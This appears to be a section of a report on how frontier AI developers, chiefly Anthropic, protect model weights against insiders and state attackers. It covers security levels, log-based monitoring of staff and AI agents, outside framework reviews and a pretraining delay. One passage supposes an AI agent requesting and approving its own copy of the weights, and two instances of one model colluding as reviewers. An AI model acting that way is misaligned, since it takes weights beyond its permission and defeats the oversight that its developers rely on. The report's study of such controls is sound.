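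Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, introduced in May 2025, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. At that time, the ASL-3 security standard did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as staff who already had access to systems that process the weights, or by states that specifically target the company. These groups include some of the most dangerous attackers described earlier in this report.

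Anthropic's recommendations are much stronger for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It says that developers of such AI should have security roughly in line with SL4, and that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive.

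Anthropic's own plan for such AI relies more on detection, with a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems. This could catch slow thefts that human reviewers would miss. But an alert after someone has copied the weights would not undo the theft, and the central logs would be useful to a spy.

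Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had chosen two and begun work on them by April 2026. The roadmap's items are public goals, not binding commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company.

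The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. All full-time employees receive the complete version. This lets staff hold their managers to account, but an attacker could read it by bribing a single employee. Under RAND's SL4, the company would treat important details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive.

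Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discusses the security of model weights in an appendix on monitoring the internal use of its AI models. Many controls on human insiders apply equally to an AI agent with access to company systems. An agent that can request a copy of the weights shouldn't also be able to approve the request, and two agents running on the same model are hardly independent reviewers.

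Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also refers to RAND's scale. It recommended security at about SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, for several dangerous capabilities, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* instead said the company would halt development of a model that reached the highest risk category, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

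### What outside reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the published frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

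The low scores partly reflect vague wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. This matters for insider threats because someone has to check the people who run the security system, including senior executives.

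The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or what the company did in practice. The scores therefore don't measure how hard it would be to steal a model, and a company with excellent security but a short policy could score badly. The review also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the scores may not fit the current version.

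A written promise can now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could encourage developers to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

### A delay to improve security

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei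 says that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision.

Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence of commitment than a policy document because the company risks losing ground to competitors. Amodei points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. The announcement shows that Anthropic did not consider its existing protection good enough for the next model, but it doesn't reveal which attackers the company expects to stop after six more weeks of work.

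In an earlier essay, Amodei also called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can check security claims that the public has to take on trust. They are also extra people whom an attacker could bribe or impersonate, so they need the same limits as employees. An evaluator can test a model thoroughly through a restricted interface without being able to copy its weights.
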